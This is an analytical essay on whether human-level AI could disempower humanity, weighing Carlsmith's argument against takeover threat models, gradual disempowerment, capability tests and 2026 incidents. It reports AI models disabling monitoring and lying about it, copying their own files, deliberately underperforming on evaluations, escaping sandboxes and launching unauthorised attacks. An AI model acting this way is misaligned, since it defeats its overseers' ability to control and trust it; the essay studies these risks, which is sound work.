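Karnofsky says that a balance of power among many AI systems would not help, because the outcome depends on how the total number and resources of AI systems compare with those of people. This is right only if nearly all the AI systems are on the same side. If a third of the 300 million copies were misaligned, 100 million hostile copies would face 200 million loyal ones, together with humanity and all the equipment it still controls. A superintelligence might overcome such odds, but human-level systems would have no advantage in ability to make up for being outnumbered. This view therefore requires misalignment to be more widespread than the superhuman view does.

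Dung thinks the hope that aligned AI could stop misaligned AI rests on several optimistic assumptions. Alignment would have to be relatively easy, and methods that work on weaker systems would also have to work on dangerous ones. The first developer to build dangerous AI would have to be responsible, and one of the first such systems would have to be able to stop the others.

However, Dung's definition of "capable" makes aligned AI a problem for his argument too. He expects many companies and states, and eventually small groups of citizens, to be able to build AGI, and he infers that some of it will be misaligned, since only one developer has to fail. But a lone misaligned system among many of similar strength would probably lose if it tried to take over, and so wouldn't be capable of disempowering humanity in his sense. To keep both premises, he needs most of the systems to be misaligned,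 or one to be much stronger than the rest, or attack to be much easier than defence.

Attack may well be easier than defense in some fields. A large force of loyal AI systems might fail to stop one hostile group from releasing a pathogen, which would kill people but leave computers unharmed. This is a serious way that human-level systems could cause mass death. To count as permanent disempowerment, the attack would also have to kill nearly everyone, or leave the survivors unable to recover, despite the loyal systems' help.

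### Control of property, machines and institutions

Intelligence is only one source of power. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is a helpful but modest advantage. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also matter, and AI systems may start with none of them. An AI system presumably doesn't need wages, so the income from its work would go to its owner. Its inventions would mostly enter the general economy, where people could use them too. A hundred million hard-working copies might therefore make their owners very rich while gaining little power themselves.

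Employers also have reason to withhold power from AI because they can't be sure what it will do. Where trust matters, they may prefer a person with good software tools, who may be almost as productive. In Grace's example, an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who used AI art programs.

Karnofsky answers that the systems could get around these barriers through human accomplices and fraud, and that people would give them access to much of the economy anyway. The accomplices could hold property that the law doesn't let AI own. This is plausible for a few servers and bank accounts, but harder to believe for enough factories and weapons to defeat the world, unless people have already automated them. The physical side of the scenario therefore depends heavily on how much control people hand over beforehand.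 Handing over control usually takes years, which gives people more opportunity to notice trouble than the sudden arrival of 300 million copies would suggest.

### Superintelligence under another name

A population of AI systems that could defeat everyone on Earth sounds like a superintelligence, even if none of its members is brilliant. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A system can have one form without another. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives the example of an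 AI on limited hardware, which might think no faster than a person and still be superintelligent in quality.

Karnofsky says his argument doesn't require superintelligence, by which he means abilities vastly beyond those of humans. He is right about the quality of the systems' thinking, but speed is less clear, because the computation in his calculation could be divided in various ways. Hardware that can run 300 million copies at human speed might instead run 300,000 copies a thousand times faster, if the software allowed it, and each of those copies would be a speed superintelligence. Extra speed can also improve the thinking itself. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) explains that an agent that speeds up relative to its surroundings has more time to reason before each decision, which makes it difficult to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

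Collective superintelligence is harder to reach than it may seem. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that Bostrom compares machines with humanity's combined intellectual capability as well as with individuals. Karnofsky's first 300 million copies, equal in number to about 6 percent of the working-age population, don't vastly exceed that combined capability, but a few billion tireless, well-coordinated copies might. Karnofsky thinks AI systems would already threaten civilisation if their population were in the same range as humanity's, which is somewhat below Bostrom's threshold. But two sides of similar strength might fight for a long time without a clear winner. For their victory to be more certain and permanent, the AI systems would have to be closer to a collective superintelligence.

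| Meaning of "superintelligence" | Does Karnofsky's scenario include it? | What this does to the charge that Carlsmith's argument has a hidden premise |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: individual systems vastly smarter than people | No | The charge fails if Karnofsky's scenario is at all likely, because people could then lose control without such systems. |
| Speed: systems that do what people do, but much faster | Only if their operators run fewer, faster copies | The charge can succeed or fail for the same hardware, depending on how its operators use it. |
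| Collective: a group that vastly outperforms humanity as a whole | Probably not at first, but perhaps by the end | The charge is close to true, but mostly because anything that defeats all of humanity must be stronger than humanity. |

A critic who uses "superintelligence" in the broad, collective sense can fairly say that the disempowerment premise depends on it. But most of Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis don't show that a large population of human-level systems is unlikely, since owners can enlarge it by buying computers, though his points about the cost of chip factories do apply. All of his objections are available to a critic who uses the narrower, quality sense, but that critic has to explain why many human-level systems wouldn't be enough to disempower humanity. Switching between the two senses makes the premise seem more vulnerable to this criticism than it is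 under either one.

Defenders of the many-systems view can make the same mistake. If they say that human-level AI is enough, but then describe a collective that thinks faster than all of humanity and invents better weapons, they are still assuming much of what made superintelligence frightening. *From AGI to ASI* concludes that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives and organisations of AI systems.

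### Losing control without a bid for power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. They say that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. That dependence gives the institutions an incentive to keep people reasonably well off even when nobody is steering them.

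David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, people would lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, but automated forces might not. Even harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, a limit that would disappear if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves.

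People might see this happening and still fail to stop it, because companies and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

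This supplies the explanation Grace found missing from the comparison with corporations. Corporations stay within bounds partly because they need workers and customers, and AI could remove that need. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not decisive, because Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, although it still taxes its people's work.

The process requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role in society. That breadth goes well beyond the minimum for an APS system, but no system has to be vastly superhuman. The process also doesn't have to be slow. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" here may mean only a few years, as "slow takeoff" often does.

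Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different process that also lacks a single decisive takeover. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, fake media have destroyed public trust, surveillance has eroded rights, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

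In this scenario, AI systems do not end up in charge, and perhaps nobody does. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why people could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the economic disruption of COVID-19. Thorstad's comparison with nuclear war is therefore a stronger objection to her scenario than to Kulveit and colleagues', in which AI-run institutions keep working and prevent people from regaining control.

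In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says their feedback loops only ever make matters worse, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology organise, fight over it and sometimes change its course. This is a fair criticism of the overall direction of both accounts, but he overstates it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length before concluding that competition would probably defeat it, though they do not show that it must. Jedlička also thinks the conflict that people start in anticipation of advanced AI could itself be among the worst disruptions.

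Kulveit and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Carlsmith's, but their argument doesn't support his fourth and fifth premises as he wrote them. The damage in the fourth and the disempowerment in the fifth must both come from unintended power-seeking. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can occur even while each AI system successfully follows its local instructions. An AI that wins market share for its company is seeking power, but as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes enormous damage, but much of it comes from criminals, governments and careless deployment.

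A person who finds these routes plausible should therefore add their probability to Carlsmith's total instead of using it to justify his 40 percent credence in the disempowerment premise. If someone gave these routes a 5 percent chance by 2070, in worlds where his premises fail, the combined risk would be about 10 percent and the 40 percent would stay the same.

The two kinds of risk could also combine. Suppose that people have already handed most of the economy, the police and the army to obedient AI systems, and that some of these systems later begin to seek power for themselves. To disempower humanity, they would need much less ability than systems that started with a few stolen servers. Gradual disempowerment would then raise the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, because people would have already given up much of the power they could have used to stop these systems.

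## How much capability disempowering humanity would take

Karnofsky, Soares and Thorstad disagree about how capable AI would have to be to take control from people and keep it. Karnofsky thinks AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity, Soares worries about much stronger ones, and Thorstad says nobody has shown that ordinary abilities would be enough. Nobody can measure the threshold directly, but some researchers have tried to work out what such an AI would need to do, and tests in 2026 show how much of that AI can already do.

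### What killing everyone would require

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied the most extreme case, human extinction, for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works on national security. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to the survival of the species. They asked whether nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate interference with the climate could kill everyone, and what an AI would have to do to make each of them happen.

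The RAND researchers found that extinction would be hard to bring about because people are numerous, adaptable and live almost everywhere. They thought that even a war with every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of it. The researchers could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, but an AI would have to pursue it deliberately for a long time while people noticed and fought back.

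The RAND report concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of crucial physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running with nobody left to maintain it. Vermeer makes the case for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom. A less capable AI could still do great harm. According to The Sociable, the report found that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

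Disempowerment includes extinction but can also leave people alive, so it can't require more capability than extinction does, and it may require much less. An AI that controlled governments and armies could make people maintain its power stations, and it wouldn't need to hunt down remote communities. If it did want everyone dead, it could take as long as it liked once it was in control. However, an AI that left billions of people alive would always have to be able to defeat a rebellion, a risk that extinction would remove.

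The RAND study supports Thorstad's comparison with nuclear war, but someone could accept all of the study's findings and still expect AI to take control. Its method works only for threats that the researchers can describe. An AI far above human level might find threats they can't, as Soares expects, so the study is better evidence about systems near human level.

### What losing control would require

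The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closer to Carlsmith's fifth premise. Its chapter on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. It leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many decisions. The chapter's scenarios don't match Carlsmith's premise exactly, because a single system that spread across the internet and could not be removed would count as a loss of control even if people still ran everything else.

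Three conditions would allow such a scenario. AI systems would have to be capable of undermining human control, they would have to be inclined to do it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. The report lists seven relevant capabilities:

- acting and planning autonomously
- deceiving people
- inferring what people believe and want
- understanding their own situation, for example that someone is testing them
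- evading or disabling monitoring
- persuading people
- copying and adapting themselves

Experts do not agree on which combination of these would be enough, or on how much of each.

Apart from self-copying, everything on this list is the kind of thing people already do, such as deceiving others, making plans and avoiding detection. The difficulty lies in doing many of these things together, in the right order, over long periods in the real world, without a mistake that exposes the plan. This supports the view that an AI could take over without being brilliant. But the report does not specify how *well* an AI would have to do each of them, and an AI facing billions of people with AI tools of their own might have to do them far better than any human could. The list is therefore compatible with a threshold either above or below human level.

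In February 2026 the report judged that AI was well short of the necessary capability. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own to new servers. But outside the laboratory, agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks. In October, a later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and recommended that institutions keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

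### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are mainly concerned with the third of those conditions, opportunity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Grace, they attribute human power more to knowledge and tools than to better brains. In their view, a more capable AI becomes more powerful only if somebody connects it to things that matter and lets it act.

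Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent an AI takeover by stopping capable AI from becoming powerful, whereas most proposals try to ensure that a powerful AI will have good aims. They want people to give each system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does and build in ways to stop it. They expect businesses to want this too, because a company has good reason to try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything critical. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.

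Thorstad asks for an argument that ordinary abilities could lead to disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, giving a reason to think that even extraordinary abilities might not. Their argument also makes the outcome depend largely on human decisions, which is less reassuring than it sounds. The difference between capability and power doesn't stop people from handing over power one sensible decision at a time, as they do in Carlsmith's story about the laboratory chimpanzees.

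An AI can also gain power through its own abilities. If it is good enough at hacking, it can take access that nobody gave it, and if it is good enough at persuasion, it can talk people into giving it access. The case for keeping capable AI powerless therefore depends on how good AI is at hacking and persuasion in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

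### Persuasion

Persuasion is one of the tasks that count towards Carlsmith's capability bar, along with hacking and scientific research. The best evidence on it comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the paper's four experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a political policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group that had chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid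 preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

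The AI won by saying more. It wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This AI was superhuman in how much it wrote and how fast, but per word it was about as good as an expert. That fits the view that speed and numbers could matter more than superior intelligence.

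But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes. Changing someone's view of a policy under those conditions is very different from getting an official to hand over control of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that tests in which people give up a small bonus are weak evidence about persuading them to do something dangerous, so these results don't refute their prediction.

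### Hacking

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Earlier networks contained a weakness for models to find, but this one, Zero Energy, had strong security and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

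In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI could not yet sustain the long autonomous work that loss of control would require. By November, GPT-6 Astra could work towards a difficult goal for well over a day and reach it. That is still much less than the months or years a takeover might need.

For the disempowerment premise, the test's most important limit is that the network had automatic security controls but no staff to notice and remove an intruder. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, the institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses for the public versions, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.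 Some of these limits made the task easier, but the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

The test had no human competitors either, so it can't show that AI outperforms the best hackers. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months people took to build the network. Thesis9 rightly objects that building a test and passing it are different jobs. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

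### Science and ordinary work

AI has most clearly outperformed the best humans in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied more of the central idea, but the agents still produced a proof that nobody had published.

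Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check every step. Much of the research that would give an AI power over the physical world involves slow and expensive experiments, as Carlsmith notes in his list of limits. The result also shows that AI agents can be very capable without gaining power. Ten thousand agents worked together on a problem that the world's best mathematicians had failed to solve, and none of them gained ownership or control of anything.

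The best AI still fails more often than it succeeds at more ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3 percent of projects, about twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra. The best agent met it on 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

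A score of 41.3 percent isn't evidence that AI falls short of Carlsmith's bar, which requires excellence at some important tasks, not competence at all of them. The score matters more for what comes after a takeover. An AI that wanted to run the world without people would have to do nearly everything they do, including the physical work that the index leaves out, while an AI that could rely on human workers would need much less capability. This is another reason to expect disempowerment to take less capability than extinction. The score also rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, so a gap in 2026 is weak evidence that one will remain in 2036, let alone 2070.

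### Whether AI now meets the bar

Carlsmith's bar also includes agentic planning and strategic awareness. The models that broke into Zero Energy clearly made plans and carried them out. Strategic awareness is harder to judge, because a system must *use* its knowledge of power when it plans. Carlsmith says that a system like GPT-3, even with a sophisticated model of the world, would not qualify unless it used that model to generate plans. Some experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that newer models do something similar. Some models scored lower than usual on a test of their capabilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

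AI in 2026 probably meets Carlsmith's bar, or comes very close, because it outperforms the best humans in mathematics and in persuasion by text, and perhaps in some kinds of hacking. A strict reader could reply that AI has not yet fully automated any of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, since text conversations are only part of persuasion and mathematics is only part of science. Carlsmith left the bar imprecise, so whether AI meets it depends on how large a task has to be.

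Suppose that current AI meets the minimum for an APS system. People are still in control, as one would expect if Carlsmith was right that this bar is closer to necessary than sufficient for disempowering humanity. Before 2026, Thorstad could say that nobody had shown how such abilities would lead to disempowerment. Now he could also point to systems that have several of them and have not disempowered anyone. The capability needed to disempower humanity is probably above the minimum for an APS system.

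The models of 2026 probably could not disempower humanity, but we can't be more certain than that, because a system that never tries to take over gives little evidence about whether it could. These models may lack the ability, the inclination or the opportunity, and all three look the same from the outside.

These results also don't test the 40 percent probability that Carlsmith gives the disempowerment premise. That figure applies only if misaligned power-seeking has already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. Nothing close to that has happened, but the lack of such damage isn't evidence that the figure is too high.

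The results bear more directly on Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070, to which he gave 65 percent. If that is now certain and his other credences from 2021 stay the same, the total rises from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. If the strong incentives in his second premise are also certain, it rises to about 10 percent. But someone who gave the fifth premise 40 percent while imagining much more powerful systems should not apply that number to systems that barely qualify as APS. The systems of 2026 have qualified 44 years before 2070, so most of the risk that Carlsmith estimated would have to come from their successors.

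### Warning shots in 2026

The capability a takeover requires also depends on how well people resist. Carlsmith expected warning shots in which AI systems lied to people, broke out of confinement or gained access to resources without permission. By 2026, researchers or developers had seen some version of each.

The earliest cases came from laboratory tests, including the models that disabled simulated monitoring. Cases outside the laboratory followed in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model, and an OpenAI system exploited weaknesses at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level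 on the company's hacking scale. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. ABC News also covered the pause in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

A month later, on 20 September, another model escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and that the mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

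These incidents may not have been misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. A model that breaks out of its sandbox because outside access would help with its task has gained a little power in a way nobody intended, but that is quite different from having its own plans for that power. Still, the same behavior could be dangerous in a more capable system with a longer task, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an AI to want power for its own sake.

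On the whole, the events of 2026 look like what Carlsmith called correction. People noticed the escapes, stopped the work and fixed particular faults before the damage came anywhere near a trillion dollars. This is also roughly what Garfinkel expected from gradual progress. At the end of September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it.

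The second escape fits Carlsmith's more pessimistic prediction that people will recognise a problem and solve only the part they have seen. OpenAI announced stronger security for its research environments on 18 August, and 33 days later a model found a flaw in one of them. Filters and switches also do not address why the models tried to escape. Training against the behaviour can backfire, because models penalised for trying to evade oversight may learn to evade the monitoring instead, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

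Carlsmith's prediction that warnings would become rarer as systems improved has not come true so far. In September the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so greater capability came with more warning. This may not last, since models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, and a fall in incidents could mean only that they had become more careful.

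### The time available to respond

Carlsmith's last prediction was that developers would carry on despite the warnings, and they did, after pauses that were short compared with the work they interrupted. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates at the highest level of danger for hacking. Thesis9 reports that the company tightened the safeguards on the public version and kept a more permissive version for approved security users. That is more careful than the reckless deployment Carlsmith feared, but it fits his argument that useful systems are hard to hold back.

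On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay, which no incident prompted, is evidence that competition does not rule out all restraint. But smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

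Governments have moved more slowly, and mostly through agreements. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and his government plans to pursue it in 2027.

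In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier, much weaker test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the hardened network in all 12 of its attempts. The institute had spent five months building that network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. When a test takes longer to build than a model that passes it, people may learn how capable a system is only after it exists.

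None of this required an intelligence explosion, although AI already does a good deal of the work of improving AI. This shows that fast progress alone can leave little time to respond. Whether that is too little depends on how long a takeover would take. If an AI would have to spend years gathering resources, as in Karnofsky's main scenario, people who respond within weeks would have many chances to stop it. They would have very few against the AI that Soares imagines, which could take over in an afternoon.

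## How much of the estimate comes from superhuman scenarios

Two people could both accept Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5 percent even if one thought that only AI far above human level could disempower humanity and the other thought that human-level systems would be enough. This is because his 40 percent credence in the disempowerment premise is an average over every level of capability, from the weakest APS system upwards.

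### One average, several answers

Let s be the probability that vastly superhuman AI arrives in time, given that the first four premises are true. Let a be the probability of disempowerment if it does arrive, and b the probability if it doesn't. Then

0.40 = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Carlsmith's other five credences multiply to about 12.8 percent, so his total is the right-hand side multiplied by that figure. The values of s, a and b below are illustrative, not Carlsmith's own, but each row averages to his 40 percent and so gives his total of 5.1 percent.

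| Illustration | s | a | b | Share of the 5.1% from superhuman worlds | Total if s falls to 0.1 | Total if s falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is decisive | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 94% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Superhuman AI makes things worse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 63% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Superhuman AI makes no difference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Someone who became certain that AI would never be vastly superhuman should cut the estimate by almost nine tenths in the decisive case, but by only a quarter in the middle case. Carlsmith's published number is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show how much his estimate depends on superhuman AI.

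"How much of the estimate comes from superhuman scenarios" can mean either the share contributed by superhuman worlds or the fall in the total when those worlds are ruled out. In the bottom row of the table, superhuman worlds contribute half of the estimate, but only because half of the worlds are superhuman, and ruling them out leaves the total unchanged. The fall is therefore a better measure of dependence than the share. As a fraction of the total, it equals s × (a − b) ÷ 0.4, so the estimate depends heavily on superhuman AI only if such AI is fairly likely *and* much more dangerous than what comes before it.

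This limits what a person can consistently believe. Suppose somebody gives vastly superhuman AI only a 20 percent chance but keeps the 40 percent estimate. Even if such AI were certain to disempower humanity, b would have to be at least 25 percent, and ruling out superhuman AI would leave a total of at least 3.2 percent. A person who doubts both that superhuman AI will come and that lesser systems could take over has to reject the 40 percent estimate, which is roughly Thorstad's position.

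Carlsmith asked Soares for something close to this breakdown in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wanted to know how much more hopeful Soares would be if takeoff were slower, if a decisive lead over the rest of the world were harder to get, or if the gap between general AI and AI that can build lethal nanotechnology were bigger. He expected such assumptions to be an important source of their disagreement. According to the summary of Soares's reply, Soares found the case that a decisive advantage is available through thinking alone "pretty open-and-shut". The summary gives no figures for the scenarios Carlsmith asked about.

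The answer also depends on what counts as "superhuman", so two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether the estimate depends on superhuman AI. Suppose the b of 0.3 in the middle case is an average of two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI becomes clearly better than the best people but not vastly superhuman, and the chance of disempowerment is 50 percent. In the other, AI stays near the level of the best people, and the chance is 10 percent. Ruling out only vastly superhuman AI leaves a total of 3.9 percent, while ruling out all AI clearly better than the best people leaves 1.3 percent.

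### Effects on the earlier premises

So far the first four premises have stayed fixed, but someone who rules out superhuman AI may need to change those too. The first premise probably needs little change, since the AI of 2026 already meets the APS bar or comes close. The premise about alignment difficulty is more likely to need changing, because people can check the work of a system near their own level more easily than that of one far above it, and Carlsmith's own case for expecting dangerous power-seeking is weaker for systems that couldn't take over easily. The premise about trillion-dollar damage is also more likely to need changing, because one of his reasons for doubting it was that the misaligned systems might have limited capabilities.

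If, for illustration, ruling out superhuman AI lowered the probability of alignment difficulty from 40 to 30 percent and that of costly failures from 65 to 50 percent, the total would be 2.2 percent instead of 3.9 in the middle case and about 0.4 percent in the decisive case. However, weaker systems are worse at judging when people will catch them, so they might attempt more and cause more visible damage. That would make the fourth premise more likely and the fifth less likely.

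### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people, including Aschenbrenner, to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own credences. The review form called for only "a loose sense" of their position on each claim. Most of the answers are in a public spreadsheet, in the same order as Carlsmith's premises. The figures below are percentages. Soares answered a shorter version of the argument in the spreadsheet, so his figures come from his written comments, where he picked them quickly.

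| Reviewer | APS systems possible | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Costly failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
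| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| *Carlsmith (2021)* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |

A twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, put the probability of disempowerment far below 1 percent but gave no figure for alignment difficulty and may have misunderstood the last premise.

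Eight of the twelve reviewers gave the disempowerment premise a higher probability than Carlsmith's 40 percent, even though critics single it out as the least supported premise. Their estimates are weak evidence that the premise is true, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and several of them work on AI risk. But the estimates do show that Carlsmith's figure wasn't unusually high among people who had read his argument closely.

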